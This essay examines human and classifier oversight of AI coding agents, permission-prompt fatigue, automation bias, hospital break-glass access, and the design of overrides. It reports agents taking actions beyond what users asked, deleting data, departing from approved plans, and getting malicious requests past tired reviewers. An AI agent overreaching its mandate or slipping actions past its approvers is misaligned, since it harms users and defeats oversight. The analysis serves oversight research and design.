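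### What a person adds to the classifier

The classifier alone blocked 800 of the commands, the tester alone blocked 6, both blocked 137, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

The testers therefore caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, or 13.6%. With so few catches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but that whole range is below 13.6%. The commands that the classifier missed apparently tended to look harmless to people as well.

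Correlated errors weaken any second check, but the correlation here is low, at about 0.09. If the mistakes had been unrelated, the pair would have stopped about 953 commands instead of 943. The person adds so little mainly because the testers caught so few commands of any kind.

How much a second check helps also depends on who has the final decision.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
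|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| Person decides whatever the classifier flags | 137 | 13.0% |

The last row assumes that people would examine a flagged command no more carefully than an ordinary prompt. A warning would probably make them more careful, so the real figure should be higher. Still, a company that adds a person as an extra safeguard could make the system much less safe if that person can release commands the classifier has stopped.

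An experiment outside programming suggests that this risk is real. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time. Had the model refused all ten instead, it would have stopped every overreaching action but also blocked three that the task required.

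Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Fewer than a third let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Auto-review, the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, can't get tired, yet it approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

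Two reviewers with the same approval rate can differ greatly in how many dangerous requests they catch. Suppose each receives 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and refuses 300, for an approval rate of 97%. The first refuses all ten dangerous requests and 290 others that seem wasteful or badly timed. The second refuses 300 at random and will most likely catch none of the ten.

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. The rise from Anthropic's earlier figure of 93% could mean that users had become less attentive, that the agent was proposing better commands, or that the two figures cover different users.

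Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This suggests that people are willing to say no when they can judge a proposal. A plan describes an approach in ordinary language and usually appears once, before the user has got used to agreeing, whereas a permission prompt may contain a line of code that the user can barely follow.

However, many users probably reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, not because it is dangerous, so 39% is not a detection rate. To compare the two kinds of review, experimenters would have to put the same hazard in a plan for some users and in a command for others.

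### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

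Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower share at every other severity level the company tested.

These are shares of only the flagged sessions, so they can differ between modes even when the rate of harm across all sessions is the same. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, it would be 2.4%.

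The users also chose their own modes, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems or been less experienced. Randomly assigning willing users to a mode, then grading a random sample of all their sessions, would remove most of these doubts. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but adds only modest support to the experiment.

### Evidence from cockpits, clinics and luggage scans

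Psychologists documented similar failures long before coding agents existed. Automation bias can lead a person to follow bad advice from a machine, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task to test how people respond to a computer aid's errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Some participants had an aid that was usually right. When it failed to announce an event that was visible on the instruments, they responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without the aid. When it recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds followed the advice, although the instruments contradicted it.

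Expertise makes people less likely to follow a machine's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

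Hospitals also have to deal with alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they accumulate. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Like approval rates, these figures don't prove carelessness. When Karen Nanji and colleagues examined a sample of overrides in 2014, they judged about half to be appropriate. A 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues is stronger evidence of alert fatigue, because it found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

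People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they aren't tired. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to find tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. After many images without a tool, they gave up searching sooner.

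Dangerous agent commands are probably much rarer than one in 100, so this effect could be strong for approvers. But part of it may come from pressing the wrong button out of habit. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the rise in misses largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. An approval system could similarly wait a few seconds before running an approved command, so the approver can withdraw approval.

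Findings like these led Ben Green to argue, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022), that many oversight rules rest on an untested assumption. He writes that most evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the protection these policies expect. He also argues that a nominal overseer creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and reduces the pressure on its vendor. Green would instead make agencies show beforehand that the oversight they propose works.

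This is a fair demand, but people may still be useful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites earlier work in which people and agents together performed better than agents alone. A person can help a great deal by supplying missing information or correcting a misunderstanding, yet still be poor at spotting a rare dangerous command.

### Newer studies of people supervising AI

Three experiments have now measured how often people catch an AI system's planted mistakes or excesses.

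| Study | What people had to catch | How often it appeared | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | Once per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | An action beyond the user's request | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in finished code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |

The pattern fits the finding that people miss rare things more often, but the tasks differ too much for the table to prove it. For example, Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands.

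In the third study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal, and the programmers had been told that passing those checks guaranteed only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor way to find mistakes.

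Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People may also review an agent's code carefully but approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other developers who did so. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code, so reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the action.

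Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and see more prompts. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative of developers in general.

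### How to test approvers

An organisation can run its own version of Anthropic's experiment and correct several of its weaknesses. In the earlier example, 50 agents refer a total of 100 requests an hour to people. Four reviewers working eight hours a day would each answer about 200 requests a day, and together they would answer 16,000 in 20 working days.

1. Write the planted requests. Base them on past incidents and near misses, and vary the difficulty. Some should be obviously dangerous, and others should need a closer look, such as a routine change that names pump 14 instead of pump 4.
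2. Make them harmless. The gateway must discard a planted request whatever the reviewer answers, and engineers should verify this before the test begins.
3. Mix them into ordinary work. Eight a day at irregular times gives 160 over the month. Tell the reviewers that tests will happen, but not when.
4. Record each decision, how long it took, and how many requests the reviewer had already answered that day.
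5. Measure false refusals. A second team judges a random sample of the genuine requests that reviewers refused, mixed with some they approved, without knowing the original decisions.
6. Ask about the misses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates noticing a warning sign from interpreting it. A reviewer who never saw "pump 14" needs a clearer screen, while one who saw it and thought it was normal needs better knowledge of the plant.
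7. Compare the results with a threshold that managers set before the test.

Suppose the month produces these results.

| Requests already answered that day | Planted | Caught | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 80 | 60 (75%) | 40 seconds |
| 100 or more | 80 | 36 (45%) | 9 seconds |
| All | 160 | 96 (60%) | |

If reviewers catch 60% of 160 planted requests, their true detection rate is probably between 52% and 67%. If they also refuse 480 genuine requests, and the second team judges that 80% of the refused requests it sampled were sound, then the reviewers wrongly refused about 384 requests, or 2.4% of all genuine requests.

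The threshold should come from the harm that the organisation can accept:

detection rate needed = 1 − (acceptable misses ÷ expected dangerous requests)

If one genuine request in 2,000 is dangerous, the team will receive about eight a month. At a detection rate of 60%, about three of them will get through. If the organisation can accept one a month, reviewers need to detect 87.5%, and they would have to catch about 149 of the 160 planted requests for managers to be confident that they do. Limiting each reviewer to 100 requests a day would require twice as many reviewers, and the detection rate, at 75%, would still be too low. The team has to redesign the process, because asking reviewers to concentrate will not be enough. The estimate of one in 2,000 will be rough, because managers can base it only on past incidents and audits of approved requests.

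Decision time is most useful for finding approvals that can't have been careful. A person needs about ten seconds to read 40 words, so someone who approves a request of that length in two seconds hasn't read all of it. A long decision time is weaker evidence of care, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but part of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

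The test will probably overstate how well the reviewers perform in normal work. It raises the share of dangerous requests from one in 2,000 to about one in 100, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted requests by their style, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting known errors and tracking review times and rates of disagreement, but they warn that this is also workplace surveillance. An employer could use the data in performance reviews, and reviewers who know their scores matter may start refusing anything unusual. Reporting results by team reduces both risks. The employer could respond to an individual miss with a break or a change of task instead of a mark on the reviewer's record.

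### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most popular remedy is to send people fewer requests. According to the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents reserves human approval for critical and irreversible decisions. The studies of medical alerts suggest that this should help, and so does the fact that Anthropic's testers performed worse as a session went on.

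*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then deteriorates. When the reviewer received all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That share fell to 42% when an automatic filter sent the reviewer only 64% of the actions, even though the filter itself let some dangerous actions run. In the same model, an attacker who hid a malicious request behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. But Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that extra requests could make a system less safe.

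Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts won't automatically make people more careful with those that remain. One group set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. This group approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Overall, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison isn't clean, because some participants joined the rules group without random assignment and the rules affected which actions people saw.

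The type of request a person reviews may matter more than the number of requests. In the earlier illustration of auto mode's error rates, the classifier blocked about 48 of 10,000 actions, eight of which were overreaching. A person reviewing only those 48 would find a real problem in one of every six, compared with one in 1,000 if they reviewed every action. The luggage-scan results suggest that they would miss fewer of these problems, but they would never see the two overreaching actions that the classifier let through.

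Prompts could also be easier to judge. OpenAI believes that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they lack expertise or are tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and classed the approval prompt as uninformative in 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it may allow anything in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action.

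There is some indirect evidence that reviewers catch more dangerous requests when they see a command's effects instead of the command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. But those developers may just be more careful people. A company could test the idea cheaply by showing half its reviewers the command and the other half its effects, then comparing how many planted dangerous requests each group caught.

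Reviewing an agent's plans is promising because people engage with them. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers already plan work with their agents as a form of oversight. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan, and Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. Plan approval therefore works best if software compares each action with the plan and requests approval again when they differ. No detection rate is available for this arrangement, so it still needs testing with planted hazards.

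Planted requests can improve approvers' attention as well as measure it. Airports show screeners artificial images of weapons for both purposes. In a 2007 follow-up to the luggage experiment, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. False alarms increased, however.

The effect may not last long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small, but they are a reason to plant requests regularly instead of once a year. Detection also rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after programmers had seen the results of the first half. Practice with the tasks could explain some of that improvement.

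If none of these remedies brings the team up to its threshold, the organisation should stop counting the approver as protection against dangerous commands and reduce the agent's access. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

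## Handling emergencies, overrides and disabled safeguards

An access control that works well in normal use can cause harm when part of it breaks, or when someone urgently needs the machine and can't pass the check. Designers have to decide in advance what happens in both cases. If they decide badly, users often find their own ways to bypass the control.

### Choosing between failing safe and failing secure

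A broken gate gives everybody the same answer, so the designer has to choose between letting everyone in and keeping everyone out. The choice depends on who is likely to be at the machine and how much harm each mistake would do. The gate should stay locked if:

share of wrongful users × harm from admitting one > share of rightful users × harm from refusing one

Suppose a hospital's medicine cabinet loses its connection to the pharmacy's computer. Of every 1,000 people who go to the cabinet during such faults, two want to steal drugs and 998 are nurses, ten of whom urgently need a drug for a patient. Opening the cabinet for everyone would allow two thefts, while keeping it locked would delay urgent treatment for ten patients. Opening it is better in this case, especially if it can still record who took what.

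This calculation holds only if faults happen by chance. If a thief can cause the fault, thieves will be present at far more than 2 in 1,000 faults, and a cabinet that opens on a fault becomes easy to rob. The case for making a gate fail secure is therefore stronger when people may attack it deliberately.

A guard door may need to stay locked to protect people outside a machine cell, yet open to let out anyone inside. Dixon (2023), in *Are your safety engineering practices really safe?*, explains that a machine that keeps moving after its power is cut normally needs a guard lock that requires power to open. The door then stays locked in a power cut, which keeps people away from the moving parts. The same lock could trap a worker inside the cell, so Dixon, who works for the interlock manufacturer Euchner, suggests adding an escape release.

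### Machines with no safe state

A fail-safe design needs a harmless state that the machine can reach quickly. A press can stop safely, but an airliner at cruising altitude or a ventilator keeping a patient alive can't.

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction in seconds, but its fuel initially still produces heat at about 6% of full power and needs cooling long afterwards. At Fukushima in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed disabled the power supply for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

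Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, can't be stopped safely, so engineers try to keep them working even when a part breaks. This is called fail-operational design. An airliner, for example, has several flight-control computers, so that the others can take over if one fails. An authorisation gate can refuse a pilot before take-off, and in flight it can still warn, summon help or transfer control. If the pilot becomes dangerous in flight, somebody else has to be able to reach the controls.

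### Germanwings flight 9525

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to reinforce their cockpit doors. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' final report on the Germanwings crash, explains how the Airbus A320's door responded to different problems.

| Situation | What the door did |
|---|---|
| The lock lost power | Unlocked but stayed closed |
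| Someone in the cabin made an emergency request and nobody in the cockpit responded | Unlocked for five seconds after a 15-second warning |
| Someone in the cockpit refused the request | Stayed locked |

The cockpit door could open if the lock failed or the pilots collapsed, but stay shut against a hijacker. Its designers assumed that the threat would come from the cabin, so they gave whoever was in the cockpit the final decision on opening it.

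The captain left the cockpit shortly after 9:30 UTC. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, someone outside buzzed to request entry. The cockpit recorder then picked up knocking and, later, violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountain at 9:41, killing all 150 people aboard. The recording contains one ordinary request for entry, but even an emergency request would have failed if the co-pilot had refused it.

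BEA considered three changes to the door: a fingerprint reader for the crew, a key that a pilot would take when leaving, and moving the door back so that the lavatory was inside the secure area. It recommended none of them, judging that attacks from the cabin were the greater danger and that each change would either weaken security or add cost for little or no security benefit.

This judgement is hard to check because both dangers are rare and BEA didn't estimate the probability of either. The danger from inside also appears to have caused a crash in Namibia 16 months before Germanwings, according to FlightGlobal. But a key or fingerprint lock that lets the captain override the person inside could also let in a hijacker who threatens the captain. Moving the door to put a lavatory inside the secure area would avoid this problem, because pilots wouldn't have to leave the area to use one, but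 passengers would lose a lavatory.

### Break-glass access in hospitals

Hospitals usually give the final decision to the person asking for access. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, states that most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, whereas health care allows it. A doctor who can't open an unconscious patient's record might give the patient a drug they are allergic to. Opening a record wrongly violates the patient's privacy, which is serious but less likely to be fatal.

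The usual solution is "break-glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. The user requests a record that the ordinary rules don't allow them to see, gives a reason and receives access. The American Medical Association describes a version in which the user must also provide extra authentication, and a designated security or compliance employee then monitors every access. Hixny, a US network through which health providers exchange records, also reviews all emergency requests, according to its *User Audits*.

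Norwegian hospitals have had two kinds of exception to their ordinary access rules. Emergency access is for real emergencies, while a broader exception covers legitimate needs that the rules failed to anticipate, such as a question from a patient who has already gone home. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, guidance for the Norwegian health sector, requires a documented justification for emergency access and treats each use as a deviation that the hospital must follow up. If the patient's life or health is at stake, staff may open information that the patient has asked the hospital to block.

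In practice, the broader exception became routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital system's access logs and found that staff used exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Hystad cites a 2009 study by Rostad of eight hospitals in central Norway, where in one month staff used the broader exception 54,096 times, or for 17% of all record views, and emergency access only 67 times. Hystad puts the emergency share at 0.07%, but if the 17% is right, it was about 0.02%.

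At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a 2008 project found that about 15% of the documents opened were opened through exceptions. About a third of the heaviest users didn't deliberately choose a reason from the list. About half of the 17 frequent users interviewed found the procedure irritating, and the rest thought people got used to it. These figures are old, so they don't show how often hospitals use exceptions today.

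Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 report by Norway's national auditor, found weaknesses in who could access electronic patient records and in what the hospitals documented. Two of the four hospital trusts it examined didn't use emergency access at all. At one of the others, usually only doctors had it, but at the University Hospital of North Norway nurses, secretaries and care assistants had it too. All four systems accepted any word or character as the reason for access, so a reviewer often couldn't tell whether the need had been real.

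Exceptions lasted from one hour in Oslo to 24 hours in North Norway. In North Norway, one employee's exception also opened the record to other staff for all 24 hours. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, and they mostly checked when a patient asked. The auditor concluded that they would discover snooping almost by chance.

Software can make the review more manageable. In a project that Oslo University Hospital finished in 2012, a program scored about 7.3 million record views by how unusual they were. It gave 150 of them a particularly high score, and managers followed up 29 of those. This greatly reduced the work, but these figures don't show how many improper views the program missed.

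Recording access can also harm patients by deterring staff from reading information they need. In one Norwegian survey cited by Hystad, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. A hospital that reviews access should therefore tell staff it won't punish them for an honest mistake about whether they needed a record.

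### The Vanderbilt medication error

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to an automated medicine cabinet to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The cabinet normally offered the drugs that a pharmacist had approved for the patient, but Vaught couldn't find Versed there, so she used the override, which gave her a much wider choice, and searched for "VE". The cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, and she selected vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

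Vaught missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and gave Murphey the drug. Murphey died the next day. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide.

Vaught told Tennessee's nursing board that overrides were part of daily practice at the hospital, which had recently introduced a new records system. She said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. If so, nurses could no longer treat an override as a sign that they were doing something unusual, even though each one removed a safeguard by letting a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist had checked the order.

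The override was also too broad, because it gave access to a paralysing drug when the patient needed a sedative for a scan. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, later recommended that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name in an override search. "Versed" and "vecuronium" share only their first two letters, so this would probably have prevented the mistaken match. The override would still have bypassed the pharmacist's check, so hospitals also need to reduce the number of overrides.

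### Why people disable safeguards

An override is a permitted exception, but people also disable safeguards without permission. A survey published in 2006 by the federation of German industrial accident insurers found that people had defeated about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or some of the time. This is a rough estimate because it comes from questionnaires rather than inspections of a random sample of machines. Even half that share would be too large to blame on a few reckless workers.

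Lost time is an obvious reason for disabling safeguards. If a guard adds 20 seconds to clearing each jam and the machine jams 30 times a shift, the worker loses ten minutes a shift, or about 37 hours over 220 shifts. The delay happens every day and a manager who measures output will notice it, while an injury may never happen. Dixon similarly says that cost and productivity pressures lead employees to look for shortcuts that save seconds.

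Some guards also prevent people from doing the job properly. A setter may need to see exactly where a tool touches the metal, but a scratched or oily window blocks the view. Warnings about the danger won't solve this problem, but a setup mode that runs the machine slowly and only while the worker holds down a control may remove the reason to defeat the guard. Pilz says that if designers don't consider users' needs from the start, manipulation of safety measures is "almost inevitable". Like Euchner, Pilz sells safety equipment, but its advice is plausible and fits the German survey.

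Needless refusals anger people as well as slowing them down. The seat-belt interlock on American cars of the 1974 model year used weight sensors in the seats, so a dog or a heavy bag could stop the car from starting. In October 1974, about a year after the cars went on sale, Congress banned regulators from requiring the interlock or a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

The interlock made people safer while it lasted. Observers found that nearly 60% of drivers in the new cars wore belts, about twice the share in the previous year's models. The remaining drivers, roughly 40%, were driving without a belt in cars designed to prevent it. A rule that works for most people can still lose public support because of how it treats the rest.

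Pilots, like launch officers, may not report their own problems because they could lose their jobs. The Germanwings co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against losing his income. BEA lists these finances and his probable fear of losing his career among the factors that may have kept him from reporting his illness. It adds that the illness had probably impaired his judgement. BEA recommended reducing the financial harm to pilots who lose their licence for medical reasons. It also called for clear European rules on when pilots may fly while taking antidepressants under medical supervision.

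### How often users bypass checks on coding agents

The same pattern has appeared in software. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that let at least some shell commands run without a prompt. Permission checks were bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions. 62% of users had either bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about a kind of command.

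A rule that allows one harmless command is good practice because it removes a prompt that people learn nothing from. But many rules were much broader. Anthropic reports figures of 5% for rules that allowed any shell command and another 43% for rules that were nearly as broad. If both figures are shares of active users, almost everyone who had created a rule had given the agent wide freedom. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

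These figures don't measure how much danger the users were in, which depends on what their agents could access. Still, a quarter of sessions begin without the check, so it isn't protecting them.

High approval rates suggest one reason users bypass permission checks, since most prompts interrupted them over something they were going to allow anyway. Gusto, a US payroll-software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. After mid-May, auto mode's classifier blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. If the classifier blocks too much legitimate work, users have a reason to leave auto mode, which brings their broadest rules back into force.

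### Designing an override

An override must be quick enough to use in an emergency but inconvenient enough that people don't use it out of habit. Six rules help with this.

| Rule | In a hospital | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The override opens one patient's record or releases one drug | An urgent need for one thing giving access to everything |
| Expiry | Access ends after an hour unless the user renews it | A forgotten exception becoming permanent |
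| A named user | The doctor signs in with a personal card | The log recording the wrong person |
| An alarm | A senior colleague gets a message immediately | Nobody noticing until the harm is done |
| Later review | Someone who knows the work checks the reason within days | Staff entering meaningless reasons |
| A limit on the usage rate | Managers redesign the ordinary rules when use exceeds the limit | The override becoming routine |

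The named-user rule works only if signing in is easy. At two of the four Norwegian trusts, staff had shared usernames and passwords, so the log couldn't reliably show who had opened a record. A personal card that signs doctors in within a second or two gives them less reason to borrow a colleague's account.

The alarm should inform someone without making the user wait for a reply. An override that needs a supervisor's approval is of little use to a doctor treating a cardiac arrest. To avoid delay, the system should also ask only for a short reason at the time and let the user add details afterwards.

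Overuse causes the most trouble at the review stage. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each case, 54,096 exceptions take about 1,800 hours a month, or the work of 12 full-time staff. The 67 uses of emergency access take just over two hours. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student thesis, used simulation and similarly concluded that a large hospital couldn't review every exception, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job.

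The number of reviewers also suggests a limit on how often staff use the override. At two minutes a case, one full-time reviewer with 150 hours a month can check 4,500 uses, or about 1.4% of the record views in Rostad's figures. If staff use the override more often than that, some uses will get no review. Managers then have to hire more reviewers or find out why people need the override so often. They should also set a separate, lower limit for each department, because a hospital-wide average can hide a serious problem in one ward.

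The recorded reasons are the best place to start a redesign. In one Norwegian system, the standard reasons included teaching, research, follow-up work and enquiries from patients. None of these is an emergency, and a hospital can predict most of them, so it could write ordinary rules for them. For example, it could let a doctor open a former patient's record for a week after the patient calls. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), proposes something similar on a larger scale, basing access on the steps of a patient's care rather than mainly on the employee's role.

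Norwegian hospitals introduced a version of this idea, in which a decision to treat a patient gives the staff involved access to the record. When Hystad surveyed users and system administrators in 2014, staff still often needed exceptions, and nobody systematically followed up the resulting long logs. Better rules can probably remove many predictable exceptions, but patients' needs will sometimes change faster than anyone can record a decision.

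A low usage rate may also mean that staff are avoiding the override because they fear the review, or are bypassing the whole system. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues write in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* that users of electronic health records often get round security rules to do their daily work. Managers should ask staff how often they needed access and didn't get it, and look for signs of shared accounts, before concluding that a fall in overrides means the ordinary rules have improved.

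## Assigning responsibility when a gated machine does harm

After the patient's death at Vanderbilt, prosecutors charged only the nurse who had used the override, although other people had designed the cabinet's search and let overrides become routine. When a gated machine harms someone, the person who let it act is usually the easiest to identify because their name is in the log, but that doesn't establish how much of the responsibility is theirs.

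Suppose the operator at the water plant approves the rise to 4.5 bar, an old pipe bursts, and the flood injures a cyclist. The agent, the operator and the corroded pipe are all causally responsible, because each helped to produce the flood. On the usual view, only people can be morally responsible, and whether they deserve blame or praise depends on what they knew and could control. Legal responsibility is what a court can make someone answer for, and it doesn't always match blame. The water company may have to compensate the cyclist although nobody there did anything wrong, and a manager who ignored a warning about the pipe may deserve blame that nobody can prove in court.

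Blame for past harm is separate from the duty to prevent future harm. An engineer who joins the plant after the flood is not to blame for it, but has a duty to correct the rule that allowed it. Pursuing blame can make that correction harder if it leads staff to hide what they know, as pilots may when they fear losing their jobs.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Normally, a machine's instructions pass control of it from the maker to the user. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because experience with ordinary candles gives the user no reason to expect an explosion.

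Matthias argues that machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
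3. Some of its harmful actions are therefore ones that nobody controlled well enough.
4. It would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

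He also considers having a person check the machine's decisions. For a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, an expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he says nobody would then need the machine. This overstates the problem, because a machine that sorts slides could still save the expert a lot of time. But he is right that a person can't properly supervise a machine that has better information than they do or acts too fast for them to follow, and this problem affects many approval steps.

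Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers can't fairly be held responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits and couldn't predict its choices. Nor can the commander if the weapon really chose its own target. The machine can't be either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't fully control but can't bear full responsibility for them.

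Sparrow thinks requiring human approval would avoid the problem only for a while. Combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the approver, so armies will be tempted to let the weapon fire without approval. The approver may also control less of the decision than it seems. If a fighter pilot fires at an icon that an AI system has labelled as hostile, the system has made a crucial part of the decision. The water plant's operator is in a similar position if software selects the readings on the screen.

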